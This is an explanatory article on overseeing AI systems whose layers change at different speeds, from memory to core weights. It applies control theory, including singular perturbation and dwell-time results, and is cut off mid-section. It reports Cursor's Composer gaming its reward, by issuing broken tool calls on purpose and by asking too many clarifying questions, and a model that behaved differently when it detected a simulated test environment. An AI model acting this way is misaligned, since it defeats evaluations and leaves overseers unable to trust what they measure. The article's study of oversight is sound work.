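# Oversight of AI systems whose components update at different speeds

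## The layers of a deployed AI system and how often each changes

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model and the components a company adds to it, including standing instructions, software tools, documents the model can look up, and notes it keeps between sessions. Each part can change independently, and at very different speeds. A note can change during a conversation, while the model may stay the same for months. A developer tests the system at a particular time and releases it after concluding that it is safe enough, but its parts then change from the versions the developer tested. Oversight requires knowing which changes could overturn the developer's conclusion, and people disagree about which part makes this hardest.

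Coding assistants such as Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code illustrate how these parts work. They read a software project, edit its files and run commands at a programmer's request. A Cursor speaker said in a talk published by AI Engineer that Cursor's agent has about ten tools for this, including tools for reading and editing files, searching the code and running terminal commands. Suppose the assistant edits a file that another program generates. The edit will be lost the next time that program runs, so the programmer tells the assistant to leave the file alone and change the template it comes from.

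The correction first enters the context, which is the text the model receives as input for its next step. The assistant complies at once, but the model is unchanged, and the correction is lost when the session ends.

Memory is information that the system writes during use and reads back in later sessions. LangChain's *Continual learning for AI agents* distinguishes two ways of writing it, neither of which requires a person to look at the entry. The agent can update its memory while it works, either at the user's request or because of its standing instructions. Or an offline job can later extract lessons from recent session logs, a process called "dreaming" in the open-source agent OpenClaw.

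A stored correction may still have no effect. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) separates the information a system could draw on from the finite input that reaches the model, and lists four failures that can keep this information from producing a useful result. In the programmer's case, the memory file might be unreachable from a new machine (availability). A summary might have shortened the entry to "be careful with templates" (fidelity). The search over memory might return other entries instead (selection). Or the model might receive the entry intact and edit the generated file anyway (utilisation).

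If colleagues keep running into the same mistake, one of them will probably add the correction to a shared instruction file, such as the CLAUDE.md file that Claude Code reads. The correction may be word for word what the first programmer typed, but it now applies to the assistant's work for the whole team. If the team keeps the file with its code, a second person will often review the edit as they would a code change.

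A vendor that collects many such corrections can also train on them. The method that takes less computation is to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a model whose main parameters stay fixed. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the trainer keeps a large weight matrix *W* fixed and learns two thin matrices *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The method that takes more computation is to change the core weights, the model's main parameters, which are set during pretraining and post-training. The correction is then one signal among billions, and the resulting weights contain no sentence about templates that a reviewer could read.

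### Who changes each layer

LangChain divides a deployed AI system into three layers: model, harness and context. A finer division is more useful for oversight because different people control different parts. Here, a layer is any part of the system that someone or something can change separately: core weights, adapters, prompts, tools, retrieval sources or memory.

The harness is the program around the model. It includes the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions), the settings, the code that decides what goes into the context, the tools and the workflow. The vendor's engineers change it when they ship a new version, but an AI agent can also propose changes. LangChain describes a method called Meta-Harness in which the agent runs through a set of tasks, and a coding agent then reads the logs from a file system and suggests changes to the harness code. LangChain used the same pattern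 to improve its own harness, Deep Agents, on a benchmark of terminal tasks.

Tools belong to the harness, but customers can often change them without the vendor. The tool policy sets which tools the system may call, with what permissions and under what conditions. A September 2026 copy of Cursor's pricing page in ChangeRadar's *Cursor* lists an internal marketplace where teams share rules, skills and plugins. Enterprise customers also get audit logs and controls over which repositories, models and Model Context Protocol (MCP) connections their staff may use. MCP is a standard way to connect outside tools to an AI assistant. An outside provider can also change what a connected tool does without changing its name or permissions.

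Retrieval means fetching documents or memory entries from a store and placing them in the model's input. For a coding assistant, the main store is the project itself, often searched through an index. Programmers change that store every time they save a revision. They review one another's code, but few teams are likely to also review each revision for its effect on the assistant.

Training pipelines produce adapters. Plushcap, which summarises company blogs, describes a pipeline built by the inference company Baseten with Trajectory, a company that retrains models on records of their use. The pipeline merges LoRA adapters into a base model, validates the result, deploys it and runs an A/B test that gives some users the old version and others the new one. LangChain notes that a vendor could in theory train a separate LoRA for every user, but in practice companies train for the agent as a whole.

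The core weights can themselves change on several schedules. Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 and later followed it with Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Cursor trained both from the same pretrained checkpoint (a saved set of weights), Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, so the pretrained base stayed the same across the two releases. The weights can also change much more often than the release names do, through a process that Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

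Companies seldom publish how often they change each layer. Where no figure is public, the table gives the event that triggers a change.

| Layer | Who or what changes it | How often | Check before the change takes effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent during a task, or an offline job later | Within a task, or each time the job runs | None required | LangChain |
| Retrieval index | Programmers, by revising the project | With each revision that the index picks up | Code review, with the code in mind | Qiu, on repository revisions as changing state |
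| Instruction files and harness | Team members; the vendor's engineers; sometimes a coding agent | At each edit or software release | The team's or vendor's own review | LangChain |
| Tools and tool policy | Team members, administrators, outside providers | At each new plugin, connection or permission | Administrator controls on the enterprise plan | ChangeRadar |
| Adapters | A training pipeline fed by production logs | Continuously, with no published interval | Validation, then an A/B test | Plushcap |
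| Core weights, Composer checkpoints | A training pipeline fed by user interactions | As often as every five hours | Automated evaluation suites | Jackson and colleagues |
| Core weights, named Composer releases | Cursor's researchers | Composer 2 in March 2026, then Composer 2.5 | Benchmark tests | *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* |
| Pretrained base under Composer | Moonshot, and Cursor's choice of base | No change between Composer 2 and 2.5 | Cursor's own selection | Cursor |

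Composer does not fit the usual picture, in which memory changes fastest and core weights change slowest. A company that released new core weights every five hours without a pause would produce more than 400 sets in 90 days, and few teams edit their instruction files that often.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor published its account in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS. The method is reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Software on the user's machine records how the user responds to the assistant's work, and Cursor's pipelines turn billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals. The training system uses these signals to calculate and apply an adjustment to all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites, including CursorBench, to check for significant regressions. If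 the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and collects the next round of data from it. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether a person signs off each checkpoint.

The speed has a technical reason as well as a commercial one. Jackson and colleagues want the data to be "on-policy", meaning that the model being trained, or a nearly identical one, produced it. Stale data makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The gains they report from A/B testing on Composer 1.5 are modest: the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Frequent updates also mean that a name like "Composer 1.5" no longer identifies one set of weights.

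Jackson and colleagues describe two problems that arose along the way. At first the pipeline discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The second problem developed more slowly. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so the model could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. This looked harmless at first because asking questions is often the right thing to do, but nothing in the reward function discouraged doing it too often, and the rate of editing would eventually have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward.

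That second case matters more for oversight because a regression test that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one could miss a slide made of small steps. To catch it, someone has to compare today's checkpoint with one from weeks ago or track a number like the editing rate over time.

### How far continual weight updating has spread

Most vendors do not work like this. In late October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed large language models as "largely static", with a fixed date after which they acquire no lasting knowledge. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) find that agents with external memory adapt almost entirely through that memory, while the core model likewise stays frozen. They argue for combining a fast memory for daily use with rare weight updates that distil what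 the memory has gathered. Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, favours a personal store of files over separate weights for each user, according to 凤凰网科技's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), a Chinese version of a podcast interview.

The main obstacle to updating a model is catastrophic forgetting, which means that training it on new material tends to make it worse at things it could do before. LangChain calls this an open research problem.

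There are commercial exceptions besides Cursor. Shopify moved its Sidekick assistant from frontier models to its own model, whose weights it keeps updating, and ZenML's *LLMOps database* reports higher quality and a 96% cut in cost. *Weight Coding* (Subbian, 2026) describes a language-model agent at Pinterest that inspected the parameters of an image-search model and edited them directly, without retraining. In online tests, the edits raised the number of items each user saved from the model's results by 8.4% to 10.7%. The model has 147 million parameters, far fewer than chatbot models have, so the result may not carry over to them. But it does mean that a program can now change even the weights, the layer that specialists have guarded most closely.

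In each of these cases, the company can easily collect a fairly reliable signal of success from ordinary use, such as an edit that stays in the code or an image a user saves. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* similarly names customer-facing work as one of the clearest early markets, because support systems produce many repeated interactions with visible corrections. It also warns that a system that keeps changing can absorb bad feedback or become "impossible to audit". As of late 2026, companies continually update core weights in a few narrow commercial products, while general-purpose assistants mostly change between releases through their other layers.

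*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, proposes a design that would blur the boundary between layers. It treats a single model as a set of learning processes that run at different rates. Its "continuum memory system" replaces the feedforward block, a standard component that holds much of the model's knowledge, with a chain of such blocks. Each block accumulates corrections from training over its own fixed number of steps, then applies them to its parameters all at once. If the slowest block updates every 4,096 steps, a block with eight times its frequency updates every 512. In this framework, the ordinary Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is an extreme case with two speeds. Its feedforward blocks have an update frequency of zero after training, and its attention mechanism, which relates each word to the words before it,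 has a frequency of infinity.

Updating blocks of the model at different speeds is meant to limit forgetting. When a fast block overwrites something, slower blocks may still hold it, and in some versions of the design it can return to the fast block. This helps if the model lost a skill, but it could also restore something a developer wanted removed. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presents Hope, a model built this way, as a proof of concept and reports that it beat standard Transformers on language modelling and common-sense reasoning. In a product of this kind, some weights would change as the model read its input, so the weights would no longer be a single layer with one version number.

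### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

The usual process assumes that a model doesn't change after training. The developer trains the model, then freezes it by stopping the training and saving a checkpoint. Testers evaluate that checkpoint, and the developer deploys it. According to Behrouz and colleagues, the separation between training and use is a product of design. It exists because developers cut the path by which knowledge from the fast levels (the context) could reach the slow ones (the weights). As long as that path stays cut, the weights that users get are the ones that were tested.

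A test of a frozen model may not remain a test of the system that users get. Qiu writes the model as P<sub>θ</sub>(*d* | *c*), the probability of a decision *d* given parameters θ and a context *c*. Freezing the model fixes θ but not *c*, which the harness, the retrieval index and the memory assemble anew at every step. A new line in the system prompt or a new document in the index changes *c*, and therefore the probabilities of different decisions, while θ stays the same. This is why Qiu treats the model and its surrounding infrastructure together as the unit of analysis.

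Even with every layer held fixed, a test can mislead if the model behaves differently when tested. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes detects that it is in a simulated environment and tries tricks there that it does not use in production. Jackson and colleagues add that simulating the computer is fairly easy but simulating its user is hard.

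Drift is any change in a layer, or in the behaviour it produces, since the last evaluation, whether or not anyone intended it. A team that adds a rule to its instruction file causes drift, and so did the reward function that led Composer to ask questions. A snapshot evaluation tests the system with every layer held as it was at one moment. Almost all safety evaluations are snapshots. Re-certification means establishing, after a change, that an earlier safety conclusion still holds. It can be a regulator's formal approval or an engineer's decision, on good evidence, that last month's tests still apply.

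### What "hardest" can mean

A layer can be hard to re-certify in any of three ways, and a layer that is easy in one way can be hard in another.

One task in oversight is detecting that a component has changed. This is easy for a company that holds the model's weights, because the file's checksum changes if even one number does. Its customers may have no file to check. Cursor, for example, ships frequent updates to people who use its "Auto" setting, in which Cursor picks the model, and they can't run this test. Changes to memory can all be logged, but when each user has a separate store, the log will constantly fill with changes, almost all of them harmless.

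It is also hard to judge what a change does. A reviewer who reads the instruction "change the template, never the generated file" can make a decent guess about its effect, but nobody can do that for an adjustment spread over billions of parameters. The guess can still be wrong, because a sentence that is harmless on its own may cause problems when combined with others already in the context.

The last difficulty is renewing approval in time. Suppose an evaluation takes two days. That is no trouble for a model that changes twice a year, but for one that changes every five hours, nine newer checkpoints will have gone out by the time the results arrive. The difficulty depends on the rate of change as much as on the layer, so keeping core weights certified can be easy at one company and nearly impossible at another.

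People disagree about which layer is hardest to oversee, in part because some are answering a different one of these questions than others, but that doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Some think core weights and adapters are hardest, because people can read a changed instruction but not a changed parameter. Others think memory, retrieval and tools are hardest, because they change constantly and separately for each user, mostly with no test afterwards. Still others think no single layer is hardest and the main difficulty is coupling, the effect of a change in one layer on how another layer behaves or updates.

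## What mathematics proves about systems with fast and slow parts

Control engineers were working on a version of this problem decades before it arose in AI products. Many machines have parts that move at very different speeds, and analysing each part separately is much easier than analysing the whole machine at once. Singular perturbation theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with such systems, gives conditions under which the separate analyses give a correct conclusion about the whole. Its theorems concern differential equations, which we don't have for a product such as a coding assistant. They therefore apply to AI products only by analogy, but they make precise what "much faster" has to mean and what a test of one part leaves out.

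### Splitting a system by speed

An electric motor is a simple case. Kokotovic (1983), in *Applications of Singular Perturbation Techniques to Control Problems*, models one using two variables, its speed and the current in its windings. After a change in voltage, the current settles almost at once because the inductance, which resists changes in current, is small. The speed takes much longer to respond. Engineers therefore often treat the current as if it had already settled and keep only an equation for the speed.

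The general form has a slow variable *x*, a fast variable *z* and a small positive number ε:

*dx/dt* = *f*(*x*, *z*)

ε *dz/dt* = *g*(*x*, *z*)

Dividing the second equation by ε shows that *z* changes at the rate *g*/ε, which is large unless *g* is close to zero. ε is roughly the time the fast part needs to settle divided by the time the slow part needs to change noticeably. If these times are a minute and an hour, ε is about 0.017.

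Setting ε to zero turns the second equation into the algebraic equation 0 = *g*(*x*, *z*). Its solution, *z* = *h*(*x*), is the value at which the fast part rests when the slow part is at *x*. Substituting it into the first equation gives the reduced system, *dx/dt* = *f*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), which no longer contains *z*. The perturbation is called "singular" because going from a small ε to zero removes a differential equation.

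The reduced system doesn't describe whether or how *z* reaches *h*(*x*). To study that, mathematicians use a stretched time variable, τ = *t*/ε. On this timescale *x* hardly changes, so they treat it as a constant, and *z* follows the boundary-layer system, *dz*/*d*τ = *g*(*x*, *z*). The name comes from fluid dynamics, where Ludwig Prandtl studied boundary layers in 1904.

### Tikhonov's theorem

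The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov proved in 1948 that, under certain conditions, these two simpler systems together describe the full one. In Kokotovic's version, the equation 0 = *g*(*x*, *z*) must have an isolated solution *h*(*x*), meaning that no other solution lies arbitrarily close to it. The fast part must be stable around that solution, so that it returns there after a small disturbance, and it must start close enough to converge to it.

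The stability condition has to hold by a fixed margin at every value the slow part takes along its path. If the fast part settles when the slow part is at *x* = 1 but drifts away when it is at *x* = 3, the theorem does not apply to a path that passes through 3.

When the conditions hold, the true *x* stays within a constant times ε of the reduced system's prediction over a given finite period. The true *z* does too, after a short initial interval in which it moves to *h*(*x*). Both the error and this interval shrink as ε gets smaller.

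Covering unlimited time takes more. Hovakimyan, Lavretsky and Sasane (2005), in *Stabilization of Nonaffine Nonlinear Systems Using Time-Scale Separation*, restate a version from Hassan Khalil's textbook *Nonlinear Systems* in which the reduced system must be exponentially stable too. If *y* is the fast part's distance from rest, it has to satisfy

|*y*(τ)| ≤ *M* e<sup>−ωτ</sup> |*y*(0)|

with the same constants *M* and ω for every *x* and every *t*. This excludes a fast part that always settles eventually but takes longer and longer as the slow part moves.

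The condition on the starting point is easy to overlook because the reduced system does not contain the fast variable. Kokotovic gives an example in which the fast part has two stable resting values. It goes to one if it starts below 2 and to the other if it starts above 2. Suppose the slow part starts at *x* = 1 in two copies of this system, but the fast part starts at 1.9 in the first and 2.1 in the second. In the first copy, the reduced system is *dx/dt* = −*x*, and *x* decays to zero. In the second, it is *dx/dt* = *x*²*t*/4, and *x* becomes infinite at about *t* = 2.83.

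### An example that depends on speed

Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem promises success only for "sufficiently small" ε. In the following system the limit is exact:

*dx/dt* = *x* + *z*

ε *dz/dt* = −*z* − 2*x*

If *z* stays at zero, *x* grows like e<sup>*t*</sup>, so the slow part is unstable by itself. But the fast part settles at *h*(*x*) = −2*x*, which turns the first equation into the stable equation *dx/dt* = −*x*. The fast part is also stable for every fixed *x*. The two separate analyses therefore both indicate stability, whatever the value of ε.

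The full system's behaviour depends on its eigenvalues, numbers whose real parts give the rate of growth (if positive) or decay (if negative). An imaginary part means oscillation. Here the eigenvalues λ solve

λ² + (1/ε − 1)λ + 1/ε = 0

and both have negative real parts exactly when ε is below 1.

| ε | Eigenvalues of the full system | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.02 and −98.0 | Settles, almost as the reduced system predicts |
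| 0.1 | −1.3 and −7.7 | Settles |
| 1 | *i* and −*i* | Oscillates forever without growing or shrinking |
| 2 | 0.25 ± 0.66*i* | Oscillates with growing swings |

Analyzing the two parts separately gives eigenvalues of −1 for the slow part and −1/ε for the fast part. These are close to the true values at ε = 0.01, a fair approximation at 0.1, and useless at 2. The only difference between these cases is how quickly *z* responds to *x*. At ε = 2, *x* has already changed by the time *z* responds to a high value of it, so the late correction pushes *x* too far the other way.

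### How large the gap in speed must be

For most systems nobody can compute the limit exactly, but Lyapunov functions provide a general way to find a safe value. A Lyapunov function is somewhat like energy in that it is zero when the system is at rest and positive everywhere else. If it keeps falling along every path, the system returns to rest.

Saberi (1983), in *Stability and Control of Nonlinear Singularly Perturbed Systems*, a doctoral thesis under Khalil, starts with one such function for each simpler system: *V*(*x*) for the reduced system and *W*(*x*, *z*) for the boundary layer. The composite function for the whole is the weighted sum

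*v* = (1 − *d*)*V* + *dW*

with *d* between 0 and 1. Write *p* for the size of the slow part's deviation from rest and *q* for the fast part's distance from *h*(*x*). Then Saberi's conditions imply that

*dv/dt* ≤ −(1 − *d*)α₁*p*² + [(1 − *d*)β₁ + *d*β₂]*pq* − *d*(α₂/ε − γ)*q*²

The first term is the slow part's own decay. The middle term is the harm that the two parts can do to each other. The last term contains α₂/ε, so a faster fast part makes it more negative, until the negative terms outweigh the middle one. Choosing the best *d* gives stability for every ε below

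ε<sub>max</sub> = α₁α₂ / (α₁γ + β₁β₂)

| Constant | What it measures | Value in the example above |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ | How strongly the slow part returns to rest when the fast part has settled | 1 |
| α₂ | How strongly the fast part returns to *h*(*x*), at every *x* | 1 |
| β₁ | How much an unsettled fast part disturbs the slow part | 1 |
| β₂ | How much a displaced slow part disturbs the fast part, mostly by moving its resting value | 2 |
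| γ | How much an unsettled fast part, by pushing the slow part, moves its own resting value | 2 |

(β₂ and γ also include any direct dependence of *g* on ε, but this example has none.) With *V* = *x*²/2 and *W* = (*z* + 2*x*)²/2, the formula gives ε<sub>max</sub> = 1/(2 + 2) = 0.25. The true limit is 1, so the formula's limit is valid but four times stricter than necessary, and a system that fails the test may still be stable.

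The guarantee is cautious partly because the analysis counts every interaction as harmful. In the example, the slow part's effect on the fast part partly cancels the fast part's effect on the slow part, and an analysis that keeps the signs of these effects raises the guaranteed limit to 0.5. For a similar system, *dx/dt* = *x* − *x*³ + *z* with ε *dz/dt* = −*x* − *z*, Saberi uses this approach to raise the guaranteed limit from 0.5 to 1, which is the highest possible because the system is unstable when ε is above 1.

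The formula also shows that the gap in speed matters only because the two parts influence each other. As long as *g* doesn't itself depend on ε, there is no upper limit on ε when influence runs in only one direction. For example, if the slow part affects the fast part but isn't affected by it, β₁ and γ are both zero.

A stable system can still fail if a disturbance pushes it too far from rest. For the system with *x*³, Kokotovic reports that when ε is below 0.01, the system returns to rest from every starting point with |*x*| < 1 and |*z*| < 10. When ε is below 0.005, the range for *z* extends to |*z*| < 20. The set of starting points proven to lead back to rest also depends on the weight *d*. In another of Saberi's examples, this set is smaller with the *d* that gives the largest bound on ε (0.0596) than with a *d* that gives a bound of 0.0534. Saberi and Khalil published the method, with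 estimates of both the bound on ε and the set of starting points, in *Quadratic-type Lyapunov functions for singularly perturbed systems* (1984).

Returning to rest is also weaker than never doing harm on the way. For that, engineers use a barrier function, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and show that it can never fall below zero. *Safe Control of Feedback-Interconnected Systems via Singular Perturbations* (2026) takes a barrier function for the slow part and subtracts a penalty for how far the fast part is from rest. One of its limits on ε is

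ε < 4ην*b*₃ / (*K*₁² + 4η*K*₂)

Here η is the margin by which the reduced system meets its safety condition, *b*₃ measures how strongly the fast part settles, ν is the fraction of that strength that the proof uses in this step, and *K*₁ and *K*₂ measure how much an unsettled fast part disturbs safety. If η is zero and *K*₁ is not, the right-hand side is zero, so a slow part that only just passes its safety analysis gets no guarantee, however fast the fast part is. Even a brief error in the fast part could make the slow part violate its safety condition. *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (November 2026) refines the method with a penalty that stays at zero until the fast part's error exceeds the margin η.

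### What a test of each part has to cover

The boundary-layer system holds the slow variable *x* constant, so an analysis at one value of *x* covers only that value. When *x* moves from *x*₁ to *x*₂, the fast part leaves *h*(*x*₁) and settles at *h*(*x*₂), provided that it is stable there. Any conclusion about the fast part therefore has to hold for every value the slow part might take. In the worked example, *z* settles at −2 when *x* is 1, which is within a limit of ±10. When *x* is 6, *z* settles at −12, which breaks the limit even though the fast part works exactly as before.

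The reduced system does not contain *z*, so analyzing the slow part requires only the resting value *h*(*x*), not the values *z* passes through while settling. Suppose ε is 0.01 and something pushes *z* one unit away from its resting value. The deviation shrinks roughly like e<sup>−100*t*</sup>, and its total effect on *x* is about 0.01. By contrast, pushing *x* by one unit moves the resting value of *z* by two units for as long as *x* stays there.

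*Reduced-Dimensional Reinforcement Learning Control using Singular Perturbation Approximations* (Mukherjee, Bai and Chakrabortty, 2020) presents an algorithm that learns to control a system from its slow variables alone, which saves learning time. The resulting controller is within order ε of the one the algorithm would learn if the fast part settled instantly. The design requires the fast part to be stable without any control.

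This asymmetry applies to changes in the value of *z*, but not to changes in the rule that *z* follows. If an engineer replaces −*z* − 2*x* with −*z* − 0.5*x*, the fast part is exactly as stable as before for every *x*, but it now settles at −0.5*x*. The reduced system becomes *dx/dt* = 0.5*x*, and the slow part grows without bound. Changing the fast part's rule therefore requires a new analysis of the slow part, even if the new rule passes every test run on the fast part alone.

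### Passing every snapshot

It might seem that testing the fast part at every value of *x* would be enough. It is not enough if *x* moves too quickly, and the standard counterexample comes from Markus and Yamabe (1960), in *Global Stability Criteria for Differential Systems*. The system has two variables and coefficients that change with time:

*dx/dt* = (−1 + 1.5 cos² *t*) *x* + (1 − 1.5 sin *t* cos *t*) *y*

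*dy/dt* = (−1 − 1.5 sin *t* cos *t*) *x* + (−1 + 1.5 sin² *t*) *y*

Freezing the coefficients at any moment gives a system with eigenvalues −0.25 ± 0.66*i*. The real part is always −0.25, so every frozen system is stable, and by the same margin. Yet with the coefficients varying, *x* = −e<sup>*t*/2</sup> cos *t*, *y* = e<sup>*t*/2</sup> sin *t* is a solution, and after ten units of time it is about 148 times as large as at the start.

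The coefficients combine three effects. They shrink the state, meaning the point (*x*, *y*), at rate 1, turn it clockwise at one radian per unit of time, and stretch it at rate 1.5 along one particular direction, which leaves net growth of 0.5 in that direction. In a frozen system the direction of growth is fixed, so the turning soon carries the state out of it, and on average the state shrinks. In the real system the direction of growth turns clockwise at the same speed as the state, so a state that starts there stays there and keeps growing. No frozen system can show this growth, because it depends on the state and the direction turning together.

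How fast the coefficients change therefore determines whether the system is stable. If the direction of growth turns at ω radians per unit of time instead of 1, stability can be calculated exactly in coordinates that turn with it. The system is unstable when ω is between about 0.29 and 1.71 and stable outside that range. Very fast changes don't destabilize this system because they average out before the state can respond.

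The repair for slow change is a theorem. Suppose that the real parts of the frozen eigenvalues all stay below some fixed negative number, and that the coefficients change at a limited rate. Kokotovic shows that the system is then stable as long as its own dynamics are fast enough compared with that rate. An appendix-like lemma in a paper about nerve cells, *The impact of high frequency-based stability on the onset of action potentials* (2024), gives an explicit speed limit. For each frozen system, labelled by a parameter α, find the matrix *P*(α) that defines its Lyapunov function. If α advances at speed λ, the system is stable whenever

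λ < 1 / max ‖*P*′(α)‖

where *P*′(α) is the rate at which the Lyapunov function changes with α. A system whose frozen versions are all stable, but for very different reasons, has to change slowly. Applied to the Markus–Yamabe system, with the angle of the direction of growth as α, the formula guarantees stability up to about 0.16 radians per unit of time. The true limit is 0.29.

Snapshots also reliably indicate instability when the system changes slowly. According to *Instability of slowly varying systems* (1972), the system has solutions that grow without limit if some frozen eigenvalues have positive real parts, the real parts of all the frozen eigenvalues stay at least a fixed distance from zero, and the coefficients change slowly enough.

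### Changes that come in jumps

Some systems switch from one rule to another instead of drifting. Switching can cause growth even when each rule is stable on its own. One example alternates between the Markus–Yamabe coefficients at *t* = 0 and those at *t* = π/2. If the system switches every 1.57 units of time, some states grow by about 44% per switch. If the switches are more than about 3.14 units apart, all states decay, because each rule has time to reverse the growth caused by the previous switch.

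João Hespanha and Stephen Morse turned this idea into a general condition in 1999, the average dwell time. Suppose that each rule has its own Lyapunov function, that each function decays at least as fast as e<sup>−λ*t*</sup> while its rule is in force, and that a switch can raise the measured value by at most a factor μ. After *N* switches in a period of length *T*, the value is at most

μ<sup>*N*</sup> e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>

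times what it was at the start. The system is stable if switches are rare enough for the decay to win. If *N* is never more than *N*₀ + *T*/τ<sub>a</sub>, it is enough that

τ<sub>a</sub> > ln μ / λ

The quantity τ<sub>a</sub> is the average time between switches, and the constant *N*₀ allows for bursts of switches. A team could make five changes in one day without violating the condition if it waited long enough afterwards. The burst can still cause a large temporary deviation, multiplying the Lyapunov function by up to μ<sup>*N*₀</sup>, so the condition limits deviations better over the long run than on the day of the changes.

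For the two rules above, the usual quadratic Lyapunov functions give μ ≈ 6.3 and λ ≈ 0.136, so the required average wait is about 13.6 units. Regular alternation needs a wait of only 3.14 units, but the guarantee for the longer wait also covers irregular timing. A better choice of Lyapunov functions might reduce the 13.6 figure.

Switching can also interrupt the fast part before it settles. *Stability analysis of a general class of singularly perturbed linear hybrid systems* (2017) covers two-speed systems that also jump. It builds on the same two requirements as before, that the reduced system and the fast system each be stable. In *Upper and lower bounds for the maximal Lyapunov exponent* (2022), the fast part approaches a set of values *K*(*x*) instead of a single resting point *h*(*x*), so the analysis of the slow part has to allow for every value in that set. If the largest growth rate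 in the resulting limiting problem is negative, the full system is stable for small enough ε.

### Learning from noisy measurements

So far every equation has been exact. A learning algorithm has only noisy estimates of the direction in which it should move, and it moves in steps. Vivek Borkar extended the two-speed theory to such algorithms in 1997, under the name two-time-scale stochastic approximation. The algorithm updates a slow quantity θ and a fast quantity φ at every step:

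θ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = θ<sub>*t*</sub> + *a*<sub>*t*</sub> × (noisy measurement of *f*(θ<sub>*t*</sub>, φ<sub>*t*</sub>))

φ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = φ<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*<sub>*t*</sub> × (noisy measurement of *g*(θ<sub>*t*</sub>, φ<sub>*t*</sub>))

Both quantities update equally often, but one is slower because its step size is smaller. The ratio *a*<sub>*t*</sub>/*b*<sub>*t*</sub> plays the role of ε. In the classical theory, both step sizes shrink over time, slowly enough that the algorithm can still reach a distant solution and quickly enough that the noise dies out. The ratio must also go to zero. With *a*<sub>*t*</sub> = 1/*t* and *b*<sub>*t*</sub> = 1/*t*<sup>0.7</sup>, for example, the ratio is about 0.13 after a thousand steps and 0.016 after a million. The time scales therefore separate as the algorithm runs, so its designer doesn't have to know ε<sub>max</sub> in advance.

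Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, cites actor-critic methods as a case where the difference in speed matters. In these reinforcement learning methods, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how good they are. The underlying equations are unstable when both parts update at the same speed, but become stable when the gap in speed is large enough. The worked example behaves similarly. With equal step sizes (ε = 1), the exact system circles its target forever.

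Vidyasagar proves that the algorithm converges to the solution on practically every run if the two-speed system is stable from every starting point. For well-behaved noise, the mean squared error falls faster than 1/*t*<sup>η</sup> for any η below 1. The best earlier bound for the plain algorithm was 1/*t*<sup>2/3</sup>. After a million steps, ignoring constants, the earlier bound is one in ten thousand and the new one is close to one in a million. The proof also covers measurements with a systematic bias, if the bias meets certain conditions. It does not cover a fast part with several resting values, like the one in Kokotovic's example, where the starting point determined the outcome.

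Shrinking steps suit an algorithm that is meant to finish. One that has to keep adapting needs steps of a constant size, and Gupta, Srikant and Ying (2019), in *Finite-Time Performance Bounds and Adaptive Learning Rate Selection*, analyse that case for linear equations. They use the composite Lyapunov function from Khalil's textbook and, as in Saberi's analysis, find that the ratio of the step sizes has to stay below a limit. Their bound on the error has two terms. One depends on the starting point and shrinks geometrically. The other never goes away, because each new measurement brings new noise, and apart from factors that change little it is proportional to

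(fast step size)² / (slow step size)

Making the slow step ten times smaller without changing the fast step brings the system closer to the ideal of Tikhonov's theorem, but it also makes this term about ten times larger. Widening the gap without loosening the bound requires shrinking the fast step too, which makes both parts adapt more slowly. Gupta and colleagues therefore start with large steps and cut them each time the error stops improving. This sped up learning considerably on two standard control tasks, Mountain Car and Inverted Pendulum.

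## How self-adjusting controllers drift and fail

When a learning algorithm controls a machine, its settings determine how the machine moves, and it uses data from that movement to adjust its settings. Engineers have studied such algorithms since the 1950s under the name adaptive control, and their failures are a close precedent for those of an AI product that keeps retraining on data from its own use. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea's first appearance in engineering to 1957, when Drenick and Shahbender defined an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it.

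The early demand came from aviation. An aircraft's tail surfaces have a strong effect in thick air and almost none near the edge of space, so a controller with fixed settings suits only part of a flight. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues proposed what became known as the MIT rule. It moves each parameter θ in whichever direction shrinks the square of the error *e*, the gap between the actual output and the desired one:

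*d*θ/*dt* = −κ *e* ∂*e*/∂θ

Here κ sets the speed of adjustment. Engineers soon found that the rule could make a loop unstable, especially with a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters.

### A controller with one adjustable gain

The simplest example has one output *y*, which should be zero, and one control signal *u*. The machine, which engineers call the plant, follows

*dy/dt* = *ay* + *u*

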